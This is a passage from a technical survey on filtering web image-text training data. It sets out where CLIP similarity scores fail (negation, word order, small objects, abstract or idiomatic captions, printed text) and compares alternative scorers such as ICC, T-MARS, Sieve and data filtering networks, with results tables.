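| Words shuffled | 214,354 | 34.3% |

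Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, found that CLIP did somewhat better on simpler sentences, choosing correctly between captions such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes" 68.6% of the time. They note that captions usually refer to what is in a picture, so the training data contains few examples of "no". This weakness probably matters less for filtering than the others, since few alt-texts describe what is missing.

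Word order matters more because it can change who is doing what. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) asked models to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right in 61% of cases with verbs and 56% with spatial relations, where guessing gives 50%. It reached 62% when the wrong caption swapped the descriptions of two objects, for example by turning a crouched cat and an open door into an open cat and a crouched door. BLIP reached 88% on those swaps, so not every model that compares images with text shares the weakness.

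Ahmadi and Agrawal found that shuffled captions naming three objects averaged 0.540, while well-formed captions naming two averaged 0.512. Alt-text that is only a list of keywords, such as "beach kite children red sand", may therefore pass a CLIP filter more easily than a short, correct sentence.

### Why contrastive training allows these errors

During training, CLIP must pick out each image's text from a batch of 32,768, where the other texts come from unrelated images. If one caption in a million describes children flying a kite on a beach, a batch containing one such caption will contain a second only about one time in thirty. A model that recognises children, a kite and a beach can therefore nearly always find the right text. Knowing the kite's colour helps only in the rare batches where a second such caption gives a different colour.

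Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether models need more than this. They shuffled the words in every caption of two standard collections, including MS-COCO, and measured how well models matched the captions with images. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. Rearranging pieces of the images also had little effect on most models. CLIP is trained on the same kind of matching, so a model can do well at its training task while largely ignoring word order and relations.

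Some of the information that cosine similarity captures poorly is still present in the separate image and text embeddings. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from an embedding which properties belonged to which object in a computer-generated scene. Accuracy on text embeddings stayed above 80% regardless of the number of objects. Accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, which was still well above chance.

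Different training can correct much of the problem without changing how the score is computed. Kargi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to score each phrase of a caption above a slightly altered version, such as "brown horse" above "white horse". The model still produced one embedding per image and one per text, but it ranked the correct short description above the false longer one in 76.4% of cases. This suggests that the problem comes more from the usual training task than from using a single embedding.

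### Why a stricter threshold does not remove near-misses

Because of these weaknesses, a filter drops good pairs about small or off-centre things and keeps pairs whose captions are slightly wrong. Lowering the threshold saves more of the good pairs, but raising it does little to remove the slightly wrong captions.

In the illustrative pool from the section on thresholds, correct captions averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Suppose correct captions about small objects average 0.285 and captions with one wrong detail average 0.295, both with the same standard deviation. A caption with a wrong detail would then outscore a randomly chosen correct one about 46% of the time, close to the failure rate that Ahmadi and Agrawal measured. In the last column, captions with a wrong detail make up 20% of the pool before filtering, and the rest average 0.30.

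| Threshold | Ordinary correct captions dropped | Correct small-object captions dropped | Wrong-detail share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11% | 19% | 19.6% |
| 0.28 | 31% | 45% | 18.9% |
| 0.32 | 69% | 81% | 17.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.32 discards most of the correct captions but barely changes the share with a wrong detail.

Go and colleagues tested whether this limit appears in real training. They ranked 2.2 million pairs from Conceptual Captions by CLIP similarity, kept different fractions, and trained a model on each. They evaluated the models on SugarCrepe, where a model must choose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one, and on ordinary image classification.

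| Pairs kept | SugarCrepe | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.7% | 7.4% | 45.7% |
| 90% | 57.9% | 7.5% | 44.9% |
| 80% | 57.8% | 7.5% | 46.9% |
| 70% | 58.3% | 7.6% | 45.7% |
| 60% | 58.1% | 7.6% | 43.7% |
| 50% | 57.9% | 7.5% | 42.5% |

The SugarCrepe score peaked with 70% of the pairs and then fell, which fits the idea that CLIP scores can be used to remove obvious mismatches but not to rank the remaining captions by their details. But the evidence is weak, because each row comes from a single training run and the peak is only 0.4 points above the result for 50%. When Go and colleagues later trained on the top 50% twice, the two runs differed by about as much.

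### Scoring a caption phrase by phrase

Go and colleagues responded with a score that measures how much each phrase contributes to the match. They call the method Counterfactual Phrase Intervention, and it works as follows:

1. Keep the 70% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity.
2. Find the phrases in each caption, and choose one noun from each.
3. Replace one noun at a time with a made-up word that has the same number of tokens and the same capitalisation and plural ending.
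4. Measure how far the similarity falls after each replacement.
5. Average the falls, and keep the pairs with the highest averages until half of the original dataset remains.

For image I, caption T and a version Tⱼ in which a made-up word replaces the noun in phrase j, the fall is

Δⱼ = s(I, T) − s(I, Tⱼ)

Here s is the CLIP similarity. Suppose the caption "two children flying a kite on a beach" scores 0.31. Replacing "children" lowers the score to 0.28, replacing "kite" lowers it to 0.27, and replacing "beach" lowers it to 0.30. These drops of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.01 average about 0.027. If only replacing "kite" lowered the score, the average would be about 0.013, and the caption would rank lower despite having the same overall similarity.

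This ranking had almost no correlation with CLIP similarity among the pairs that passed step 1 (0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1), so it measures something different. Go and colleagues compared the resulting half of the dataset with three alternatives by training two models on each.

| Training data | SugarCrepe | Relations in VL-CheckList | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 57.8% | 37.7% | 7.3% |
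| Random half | 57.6% | 39.2% | 7.1% |
| Half with the highest CLIP similarity | 58.0% | 38.6% | 7.3% |
| Half chosen by phrase substitution | 58.5% | 39.6% | 7.4% |

Phrase substitution came first on all three tests, but by small margins. On VL-CheckList, which tests whether a model recognises relations between objects, it gained 1.9 points over the full dataset, though a random half of the data gave most of the same gain. The gain was larger for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to tell captions from altered copies. NegCLIP's score on relations rose from 37.7% with all the pairs to 41.6% with the selected half.

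Go and colleagues say that a high score shows only that the similarity changed, so the method doesn't check whether a phrase is true. It replaces nouns, so if a caption calls a red kite blue, it doesn't test the word "blue" separately. A false noun could even count in a caption's favour. Kargi and colleagues found that plausible false details usually raise the similarity, so replacing one with a made-up word may lower it, just as replacing a true detail would.

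### Scoring tiles or regions instead of the whole image

An object that fills a quarter of a CLIP patch in the full image can fill several patches in an enlarged crop. Zhang, Shen and colleagues cut each image into 166 overlapping tiles of six sizes, from the whole image down to a ten-by-ten grid. They embedded every tile and scored the image by the highest similarity between any tile and the search term.

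The tiles helped most with small objects. On computer-generated scenes, Recall@1 rose from 4.4% to 14.6% for small objects and from 13.6% to 15.3% for large ones. Results on other collections depended on the model. With ViT-L/14, Recall@1 rose from 15.1% to 22.0% on LVIS and from 56.7% to 59.4% on MS-COCO. With ViT-B/16, the gains were smaller, and on a set of computer-generated shop scenes the tiles lowered Recall@1 from 24.6% to 23.1%.

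Embedding tiles takes a lot of computing time and storage for a web-sized dataset. Wang and colleagues took about 50 hours on one graphics processor to embed 110 million pairs. With 166 tiles per image, the same work could take around 8,000 hours, or most of a year. The tile embeddings take up 333 kilobytes per image instead of 2.2, or 333 terabytes for a billion images. Zhang, Shen and colleagues also trained a small network to merge the tiles into one embedding, which solves the storage problem, but CLIP still has to process every tile first.

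Taking the highest score among many tiles also raises the scores of mismatched pairs, because one tile may resemble the text by chance. Suppose an unrelated text's scores with the tiles have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores were independent, the highest of 166 would average about 0.23. Overlapping tiles have similar scores, so the real increase would be smaller, but a threshold chosen for whole images would still let through more mismatched pairs.

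No small tile will match a full caption such as "a woman reading on a bench with a sparrow at her feet", so the sparrow needs to be compared separately. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) found that text embeddings of single objects worked well for finding images, but that averaging several into one embedding gave a Recall@10, another measure of search accuracy, of 0.094, compared with 0.230 for ordinary CLIP. A filter would therefore need to score each phrase separately and limit how many can match poorly.

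Object detectors can score regions with less compute, because they process the whole image once and then score the parts that may contain an object. Their scores still depend on the object's size. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) tested three detectors that can search for any object named in text. With the same search text, GroundingDINO's average score was 0.180 for small objects and 0.520 for large ones, and the other two detectors showed the same pattern. Choosing the best threshold for each size improved F1 by 0.102 for large objects but only 0.001 for small ones, so a lower threshold for small objects would not solve the problem.

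A model that attends to the right region can still miss a wrong detail there. *MulCLIP* (2025) reports a test in which models had to pick the correct caption for a marked region over versions with changed details, such as colour or material. Even after fine-tuning on detailed captions, the best model chose correctly in only 19% of the hardest cases.

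## Abstract and subjective captions

Many web texts express wishes, opinions or ideas that no photograph could show. *ICC* (Yanuka, Alper and colleagues, 2024) defines visual concreteness as the degree to which a text describes what is visible in a scene in a way that readers can vividly imagine. "A sandwich sits on a small blue plate" is highly concrete, while "It does not look like something I would want to eat" is not, even beside a picture of the same sandwich.

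CLIP scores are unreliable for abstract text. Some remarks score high although they describe very little, and some captions that give a title, mood or idea score low although they suit the image.

### Remarks that score too high

Yanuka and colleagues list the Conceptual Captions text "want a ring like this!" among captions with high CLIP similarity and low concreteness, along with "poaching still remains the biggest threat to tigers". The pictures show the ring and the tigers but not the wish or the poaching. Because these captions are related to their images, even a perfect detector of unrelated text would keep them.

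Abstract and subjective captions seem to be common even in filtered data. Every pair in LAION-400M passed a CLIP similarity threshold of 0.3, yet Yanuka and colleagues report, without giving an exact figure, that only a small portion of its captions are highly concrete.

Abstract and subjective captions can pass a similarity filter because one concrete noun can account for most of the score. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) introduced a way to trace a CLIP score back to individual words and image regions. It measured the average importance of each of the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of MS-COCO captions and compared this with human ratings of how concrete the words are. Concreteness explained 32% of the variation in importance. Word frequency had no obvious effect, although the frequencies came from a public text collection because CLIP's training data is private.

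In a second experiment, *Grad-ECLIP* combined nouns that fitted 60 photographs with words that did not, such as "white horse" for a picture of a horse that was not white. The wrong word alone usually scored lower than the noun, but the whole phrase scored nearly as high as the noun. The words around "ring" in the jewellery caption probably affect its score just as little.

### Fitting text that scores too low

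The opposite error occurs with news photographs. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on images from New York Times articles, where 95% of captions name at least one person, place or other entity, and most interpret the scene instead of listing its objects. For each image, 20 people chose which of two machine-written captions was closer to the newspaper's own. CLIPScore matched their choices 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. METEOR and BLEU-4, two older measures that compare a caption's wording with the original, reached 93% and 91%. The task favoured these two measures because people were also judging closeness to the original, but CLIPScore's 65% is still poor.

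*Focus! Relevant and Sufficient Context Selection for News Image Captioning* (2022) used CLIP to pick the sentences in an article that best matched its photograph. The selection missed names of things that can't be seen and sentences that summarised the main story.

Text that adds context doesn't always score low, though. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024) used Concadia, the dataset of Wikipedia images, which pairs each image with a description that could replace it and a caption that supplements it. One description mentions a black-and-white photograph of Jimi Hendrix playing an electric guitar, while the caption gives his name, the venue and the date. CLIP scored the description higher in 49.4% of cases, no better than chance. A famous name can raise the score much as a concrete noun does, so the texts most at risk of a low score are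 probably those with nothing CLIP can recognise. Film plots often have this problem, and the scores were worse at separating right plots from wrong ones than at doing so for photo captions.

### Why abstract text has no close image

An abstract text can fit many different images. "Freedom" might accompany a bird, an empty road or a crowd in a square, but CLIP has to give the word a single embedding. Suppose m images fit a text, and the cosine between any two of their embeddings is c. Wherever CLIP places the text, its average cosine with those images can't exceed

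√(1/m + (1 − 1/m)c)

The best position is along the average of the images, and for large m the limit is close to √c. If pictures of rings have a cosine of 0.8 with one another, the limit for "ring" is about 0.89. If pictures of freedom have a cosine of 0.4, the limit for "freedom" is about 0.63. Real scores are much lower because of the gap between image and text embeddings, but a text with varied images is still at a disadvantage.

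Very vague text is an exception, since words such as "photo" score well with almost any image. *HYPE* (2024), a paper on filtering web data, describes such text as well aligned with its image but lacking specificity, and filters for both alignment and specificity.

### Idioms and specialist terms

Idioms are a useful test because the same words can be pictured literally or figuratively. In *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding*, Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues (2026) had language experts produce five pictures for each expression. For "green fingers", which means skill at gardening, one picture shows the figurative meaning, one shows the literal meaning, two show something related to one of the meanings, and one is unrelated. The researchers then ranked the pictures by cosine similarity to the bare expression, using EVA-CLIP-18B, a very large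 CLIP model.

| Language | Literal picture first | Figurative picture first |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90.0% | 6.0% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 58.0% | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 31.6% | 14.0% |
| Turkish | 23.2% | 14.3% |
| Ecuadorian Spanish | 23.4% | 37.5% |

The literal picture isn't a wrong answer when the expression appears without a sentence around it, so the English row shows a strong preference for literal pictures rather than a 90% error rate. Still, that preference suggests that a photograph of a keen gardener captioned "green fingers" would score lower than it should. In Turkish, both figures are close to the 20% expected from guessing, so the model may not have learned many of the expressions.

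*More Than Meets the Eye* (He, 2026) removed the ambiguity by giving models a short description of the intended meaning, literal or figurative, and asking them to choose among the five pictures. Random guessing would again be correct 20% of the time.

| Type of model | Detailed pictures | Simple icons |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style models | 42.3% | 58.7% |
| Open generative models | 61.8% | 74.2% |
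| GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78.5% | 91.3% |

CLIP-style models chose wrongly more than half the time on detailed pictures even when the text spelled out the meaning, so ambiguity can't be the only cause of these errors. *PolyFrame at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2* (2026), which describes a system for matching idioms with pictures, notes that figurative uses are often under-represented in the training data of CLIP-style models.

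Specialist text can cause a similar problem, because a general model recognises only the most familiar term. In an example from *Grad-ECLIP*, OpenAI's CLIP matched a chest X-ray to its report mainly through the word "lobe" and highlighted the whole lobe of the lung. A version fine-tuned on X-rays highlighted the abnormality described in the report.

### Measuring concreteness from a dataset's own images

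Three years before CLIPScore, Hessel, Mimno and Lee (2018), in *Quantifying the visual concreteness of words and topics in multimodal datasets*, measured concreteness by checking whether the images that go with a word look alike. Pictures tagged "dogs" form tight clusters, while pictures tagged "beautiful" include flowers, sunsets and weddings. For each image with a given word, they found the 50 most similar images in the dataset and counted how many had the same word. The score is

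concreteness(w) = (average count for word w) / (k · n_w / n)

Here k is the number of neighbours, n_w is the number of images with the word, and n is the number of images in the dataset. The denominator is the count expected by chance, which keeps words such as "and" from scoring high just because they are common. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images have the word "dogs". By chance, an average of 0.5 of an image's 50 neighbours would have it. If the actual average is 20, "dogs" scores 40. If "beautiful" is equally common but its average is 1, it scores 2.

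Concreteness scores depend on the dataset. "London" was the ninth most concrete word in MS-COCO, where it usually accompanies images of Big Ben or double-decker buses. On Flickr it ranked 1,110th, because people use it to tag all kinds of photographs taken in the city. A fixed list of concrete words would miss this difference.

Hessel, Mimno and Lee also trained models to match images with text in 320 set-ups and found that concrete words and topics were easier to match. For the best models, concreteness explained 64% of the variation in how easily topics were matched on Wikipedia, 33% for words on Flickr, 15% on MS-COCO and 11% in historical books. Word or topic frequency explained less than 1% on all four datasets. However, the method scores words and topics, while a filter needs a score for a whole caption, which can be mostly abstract even if it contains a concrete word, as "want a ring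 like this!" does.

### How ICC scores a whole caption

ICC, short for Image Caption Concreteness, scores a caption without its image. Yanuka and colleagues reasoned that a concrete caption should survive conversion into a picture and back, while an abstract one should lose much of its content. They built the score in four steps:

1. Have an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, draw the caption, and have a captioning model, BLIP-2, describe the result. Measure how close the new caption is in meaning to the original.
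2. Convert the caption into a CLIP text embedding, and have a language model, Llama 2, reconstruct the words from it. Measure how many characters would have to change to recover the original.
3. Adjust both measurements for caption length, since short captions are easier to reconstruct.
4. Train a small text model to predict a combination of the two from the caption alone.

Each route makes mistakes that the other can correct. The image route turned "keep an eye on the ball when it comes to investments" into "a soccer ball on a green field", which scored only 0.19. The CLIP embedding preserved the sentence almost perfectly, so it scored a misleading 0.91. The image route also turned a caption about a nurse mopping a surgeon's brow into "two people in protective gear", which scored 0.25 although the original was concrete. The CLIP route gave that caption 0.77.

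Yanuka and colleagues fitted the combination to 244 captions they had labelled by hand:

combined score = σ(13.2V + 3.6S − 9.4)

V is the score from the image route, S is the score from the CLIP route, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. With the scores above, the formula gives both captions about 0.03. The final ICC scores were 0.1 for the investment advice and 0.72 for the nurse, so the small model seems to have learned what concrete text generally looks like instead of copying each noisy measurement. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 before step 4 to 0.72 after it, which supports this.

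The small model also makes the method fast enough to be practical. Scoring 8 million captions takes about 50 hours on one GPU, compared with roughly 16,000 hours for the two full routes.

### Agreement with people

Yanuka and colleagues compared ICC with human concreteness ratings for 14,562 nouns and for 500 LAION-400M captions chosen to range from abstract to concrete. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

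| Method | Nouns | LAION captions |
|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Probing CLIP's text encoder | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Average CLIP similarity to generated images | 0.55 | 0.29 |

ICC's lead on captions may be somewhat inflated. The same team labelled the test captions and the 244 captions used to fit the formula, so ICC may partly reflect that team's idea of concreteness. The printed prompt for the GPT models also set a scale of 1 to 5 but described 10 as highly visual, which could have made their scores less accurate.

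Grammar also has little effect on ICC scores. A caption that placed a computer by a tree and a boy beside a table holding a keyboard scored 1.0, and the list "computer tree boy table keyboard" scored 0.89. Because ICC doesn't use the image, it can't detect whether a concrete caption is true. It therefore has to be used alongside a similarity score rather than in place of one.

### Training on the captions ICC selects

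Yanuka and colleagues took 8 million pairs from LAION-400M, kept between 100,000 and 500,000 of them with each filter, and trained new models on each subset. For captioning, they applied ICC on top of ordinary CLIP filtering. They trained each model for 2 million iterations, which probably means 2 million examples, because they compare this figure with DataComp's training budget. Training on 100,000 pairs would then use each pair about 20 times.

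The other filters were T-MARS, which removes images whose printed text repeats the caption; PACScore, a retrained CLIP score; and a rule that keeps grammatically complex captions containing an action. The table gives results on MS-COCO. CIDEr measures how much distinctive wording a generated caption shares with captions written by people, and retrieval is the share of searches that rank the right image first.

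| Filter | CIDEr, 100,000 kept | CIDEr, 500,000 kept | Retrieval, 100,000 kept | Retrieval, 500,000 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| CLIP score | 2.5 | 15.1 | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Complexity and action | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| T-MARS | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| PACScore | 5.5 | 8.6 | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| ICC | 35.8 | 30.9 | 14.4% | 14.6% |

ICC's advantage is large, but the captioning test particularly favors it. People wrote the MS-COCO captions to describe what is visible, so a filter that selects concrete text also selects text that resembles the reference captions. ICC's retrieval gains are smaller, but they are harder to explain by similarity in caption style alone.

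CLIP filtering did worse than random selection on retrieval, although it clearly helped in DataComp. The pool here had already passed LAION's CLIP threshold, which had removed most unrelated text. Keeping the top 1% by a similar score then selected only extreme cases, and Yanuka and colleagues suspect that many were images with the caption printed in them.

### Noise, or language worth learning

Researchers disagree about whether to discard abstract pairs. Yanuka and colleagues argue that these pairs give a weak training signal, and that a captioning model trained on them may learn to invent opinions, such as disliking the food in a picture. Earlier evidence also favours descriptive text. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) found that one MS-COCO pair was about as useful for training CLIP as two from Conceptual Captions or five from a Flickr collection. With more descriptive captions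 written by a model, 100,000 images from each of the other two sources worked as well as MS-COCO, so the original captions were the main problem.

In *Concrete Jungle*, Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) changed one word in a caption, had a model edit the image to match, and used the altered pairs to train CLIP to make finer distinctions. A CLIP-style model matched images to the right caption in 92% of cases when the changed words were highly concrete, and in 84% when they were less concrete. They conclude that concrete words give a stronger signal. However, image generators may struggle to draw an abstract change, and the experiment did not test whether real abstract captions are useful.

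Abstract text may be worth keeping because people learn from it. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) reports a study in which people rated descriptions as better for imagining a picture, but captions as better for learning things the picture could not show. Yanuka and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the captions ICC discards may contain important information, which news captioning and the analysis of feelings may need.

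Hessel, Mimno and Lee left open whether abstract concepts are noise or a signal that is harder to learn, and suggested testing models on abstract and concrete examples separately. Results from He show that some models, including GPT-5 and Claude, can connect pictures with figurative meanings fairly well. But those two also learned from enormous amounts of text, so their success doesn't show that they learned this from abstract image-text pairs.

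The right choice depends partly on what the model is for. Zur and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to prefer descriptions, which raised the correlation between its scores and blind and low-vision people's ratings of alt-text from 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.29. But training the model directly on this preference lowered its ImageNet score by about ten points, even with the gentler of two fine-tuning methods.

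The evidence favours dropping abstract pairs when training a captioning model with a small training budget, but it is still unclear whether to drop them for a large general model. Yanuka and colleagues tested their models only on collections of concrete captions, and none of these studies compared how well models understand abstract language when trained with and without abstract pairs.

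## Scorers built to correct the weaknesses of CLIP scores

CLIP scores rise when an image has its caption printed on it, and they repeat errors that CLIP learned from web data. Earlier sections described partial remedies: s-CLIPLoss corrects each score against a batch, LEMoN uses neighbouring pairs, phrase substitution tests one noun at a time, and ICC rates the text without the image. The scorers in this section go further by altering the image before CLIP scores it, using a different model, or training a new one to filter.

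Most developers tested these scorers on DataComp's medium scale, which has a pool of 128 million pairs. A model trained on the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP ViT-L/14 scores gets 27.3% on ImageNet and averages 32.8% over 38 tasks, so a new scorer has to beat those figures.

### Masking printed text

CLIP can recognize text in images, so a book cover whose alt-text is the book's title gets a high score whatever else is on the cover. For *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 random LAION pairs by hand. In nearly 40% of them, text printed in the image overlapped with the caption, and in about half of those the printed text was the only thing that matched.

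Deleting every such image would waste good pairs, such as a photograph of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" with the caption "vintage wine". T-MARS, short for Text Masking and Re-Scoring, tries to keep these:

1. Run a text detector that finds where there is writing in the image, without reading it.
2. Paint over each piece of writing with the average colour of the pixels around it.
3. Compute the CLIP similarity between the masked image and the original caption.
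4. Drop the pairs with low scores, and train on the original, unmasked images of the rest.

Suppose the wine bottle image scores 0.33 before masking and 0.29 after it, while an image of a plain mug with the slogan "World's Best Dad" falls from 0.34 to 0.17. Filtering at 0.281, the threshold Maini and colleagues used on DataComp, would remove only the mug image.

The table shows what T-MARS kept from the 500 pairs when it dropped half of them. The text-match rule is an older method that reads the text in images and removes any image whose text shares five consecutive characters with its caption.

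| What matches the caption | Share of pairs | Kept by T-MARS | Kept by text-match rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture, with no writing in it | 46.7% | 67% | 99% |
| The picture, with unrelated writing | 9.8% | 71% | 89% |
| Both the picture and the writing | 19.1% | 48% | 22% |
| Only the writing | 20.7% | 7% | 8% |
| Nothing | 3.7% | 29% | 100% |

T-MARS removed nearly all the images whose captions matched only the writing in them, and kept twice as many images as the text-match rule did when the caption matched both the writing and the rest of the picture. But it also removed a third of the ordinary pictures with matching captions. Its last step still uses a CLIP score, so a correct caption about a small or off-centre object is as likely to fail as before.

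On DataComp's medium scale, T-MARS reached 33.0% on ImageNet and averaged 36.1%, 5.7 and 3.3 points above the plain CLIP filter. On the small scale, with a pool of 12.8 million pairs, the average rose from 16.4% to 17.9%. T-MARS adds one pass of the text detector over every image. Reading the text would take about ten times as much compute as detecting it, and text-recognition software often misreads web images.

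Maini and colleagues also measured how much harm these images do. They trained models on 180,000 good pairs plus varying numbers of other types, then tested them on ten ImageNet classes. Pairs that matched only through printed text lowered accuracy about as much as mislabelled pairs. Pairs with a matching picture raised accuracy by a similar amount whether or not the image contained writing. Removing a bad pair helped about three times as much as adding a good one. But the pairs that matched only through text used unrelated pictures with the caption's title printed over them, so they may have been more harmful than real book covers, which at least look like books.

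T-MARS did slightly better when Maini and colleagues combined it with a score based on forgetting. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on Conceptual Captions for five passes and averaged each web pair's similarity across them. Pairs that the model forgot early got low averages. Keeping only the pairs that both methods selected gave 33.8% on ImageNet and an average of 36.2%.

### Captioning the image and comparing two texts

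CLIP learned from noisy alt-text, so it gives high scores to some texts that often accompany a kind of picture without describing it. In an example from *Sieve* (Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues, 2023), a picture of a living room with the alt-text "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand" scored 0.30, while a picture of an indoor swimming pool with the text "A view of the interior pool" scored only 0.23.

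Sieve avoids comparing images with text directly. A captioning model describes the image, and a language model then compares that description with the alt-text:

1. Have BLIP write eight captions for the image, choosing words partly at random so that the captions differ.
2. Delete phrases such as "a photo of" from the captions and the alt-text.
3. Turn every text into an embedding with a small model trained to recognise sentences with similar meanings.
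4. Take the highest cosine between the alt-text and any of the eight captions.

If C₁ to C₈ are the captions, T is the alt-text and e is the sentence model, then

Sieve score = maxⱼ cos(e(Cⱼ), e(T))

For the swimming pool, BLIP generated the caption "a large indoor swimming pool with a skylight", which is close in meaning to the alt-text. For the living room, its caption mentioned a large window and a couch, and the pair scored 0.12.

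Step 2 matters because shared phrasing also raises the sentence model's similarity scores. "A picture of a cat" scored 0.520 with "A picture of a happy dog" but only 0.469 with "An animal". With the opening phrases removed, the scores were 0.389 and 0.569, which correctly ranks "An animal" as the closer match.

The choice of sentence model matters even more. When Mahmoud and colleagues used CLIP's own text encoder to compare the captions with the alt-text, training on the filtered data gave 18.0% on ImageNet, compared with 17.6% without filtering and 29.6% with the dedicated sentence model.

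Sieve did better than CLIP scores on the medium scale, and averaging the two scores did better still. On the large scale, with 1.28 billion pairs, Sieve alone fell slightly behind on ImageNet and on the 38-task average, but it was well ahead on retrieval.

| Filter | Medium: ImageNet | Medium: average | Large: ImageNet | Large: retrieval | Large: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 27.3% | 32.8% | 57.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |
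| Sieve | 29.4% | 34.6% | 57.3% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Both averaged | 30.3% | 35.4% | 59.7% | 51.1% | 54.6% |

The gain in retrieval makes sense, since Sieve favours texts that resemble descriptions, but models trained on Sieve's selection did worse at reading digits and at guessing the country where a photograph was taken. BLIP's captions rarely include a picture's location, so a correct text about a place can score low.

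Generating eight captions takes far more computing than producing one embedding. Using a single caption instead lowered the average from 34.0% to 32.5%, about the same as plain CLIP scoring, so most of Sieve's advantage depends on the extra captions. The extra captions also make it more likely that a small object will be mentioned. A wrong detail is harder to catch this way, because a sentence model probably also places "a red kite" and "a blue kite" close together.

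### Networks trained to filter

A data filtering network is a model trained mainly to decide which pairs to keep. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP models that classify images better also make better filters. They filtered the medium pool with many different CLIP models and trained a new model on each result. The filters' ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the models trained on their selections. One filter was as good as OpenAI's models although its ImageNet accuracy was about 30% lower.

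The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M and replaced a growing share of them with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' classification accuracy declined steadily as that share grew, but even a small share was enough to make the data they selected only slightly better than unfiltered data.

The difference probably arises because a model only has to rank the right label above the wrong ones to classify a photograph, but to filter data it also has to give a low score to text like "add to basket" beside a photograph of shoes. A model trained on raw alt-text has learned to associate the two.

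A filter could also be an ordinary classifier that separates good-looking data from raw web data. Fang and colleagues tried several kinds on the medium scale:

| Filter | Trained on | ImageNet | 38-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | ImageNet as the good examples | 26.6% | 29.5% |
| Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | Conceptual 12M as the good examples | 21.8% | 27.6% |
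| Model that reconstructs hidden parts of a pair | Conceptual 12M | 23.7% | 29.7% |
| CLIP | Conceptual 12M | 28.9% | 33.5% |

OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size was trained on over thirty times as many pairs and reached 28.5% and 33.8%, so a small but fairly clean training set was enough to match it.

Fang and colleagues built their best filter by training OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuning it on MS-COCO, Flickr30k and ImageNet. They used it to keep the top 15% of each DataComp pool. The table compares these subsets with the top 30% by plain CLIP score.

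| Scale | Plain CLIP: ImageNet | Best filtering network: ImageNet | Plain CLIP: average | Best filtering network: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 27.3% | 37.1% | 32.8% | 37.3% |
| Large | 57.8% | 67.8% | 52.9% | 56.0% |
| Largest | 76.4% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 66.9% |

Much of the ImageNet gain comes from fine-tuning on data similar to the test data. At the large scale, fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, but raised the average score only from 55.0% to 56.0%. The advantage in average score also shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.9 as the pool grows.

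The network is an ordinary CLIP model, so scoring a pair with it takes no more compute than usual, and Fang and colleagues say that training it takes less than a fiftieth of the compute needed to train the final CLIP model. The main obstacle is that the 357 million verified pairs belong to Apple and are not public. A version trained only on public data (Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M and 15 million Shutterstock pairs) reached 30.7% on ImageNet and averaged 34.9% on the medium scale. This was a smaller improvement over plain CLIP than the version trained on Apple's data achieved, and on the large scale the average rose by less than a point.

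The verified pairs were evidently more useful for training the filter than as extra training data for the final model. When Fang and colleagues added all 357 million to the data their best filter had selected from the largest pool, the final model's ImageNet accuracy went from 81.4% to 81.3%. Adding them to data selected by OpenAI's CLIP gave only 77.4%.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model that answers questions about pictures can grade a pair directly. The simplest way is to ask it whether the caption is correct. In the earlier test of swapped MS-COCO captions, this worked better than CLIP scores but took 0.07 seconds per pair. At that speed, one processor would need about 28 years to grade DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs. Computing their CLIP embeddings at the speed Wang and colleagues reported would take roughly eight months.

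In 2025, researchers tried to reduce the computation needed for scoring by training small models to copy the grades of large ones. *Trust the Model* (Toibazar, Al-Badawi et al., 2025) used 5,000 image-text pairs, half from Conceptual 12M and half with detailed machine-written captions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash graded each pair from 1 to 10 with a written reason, and people reviewed the results. *Trust the Model* then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, to produce the same grades and reasons.

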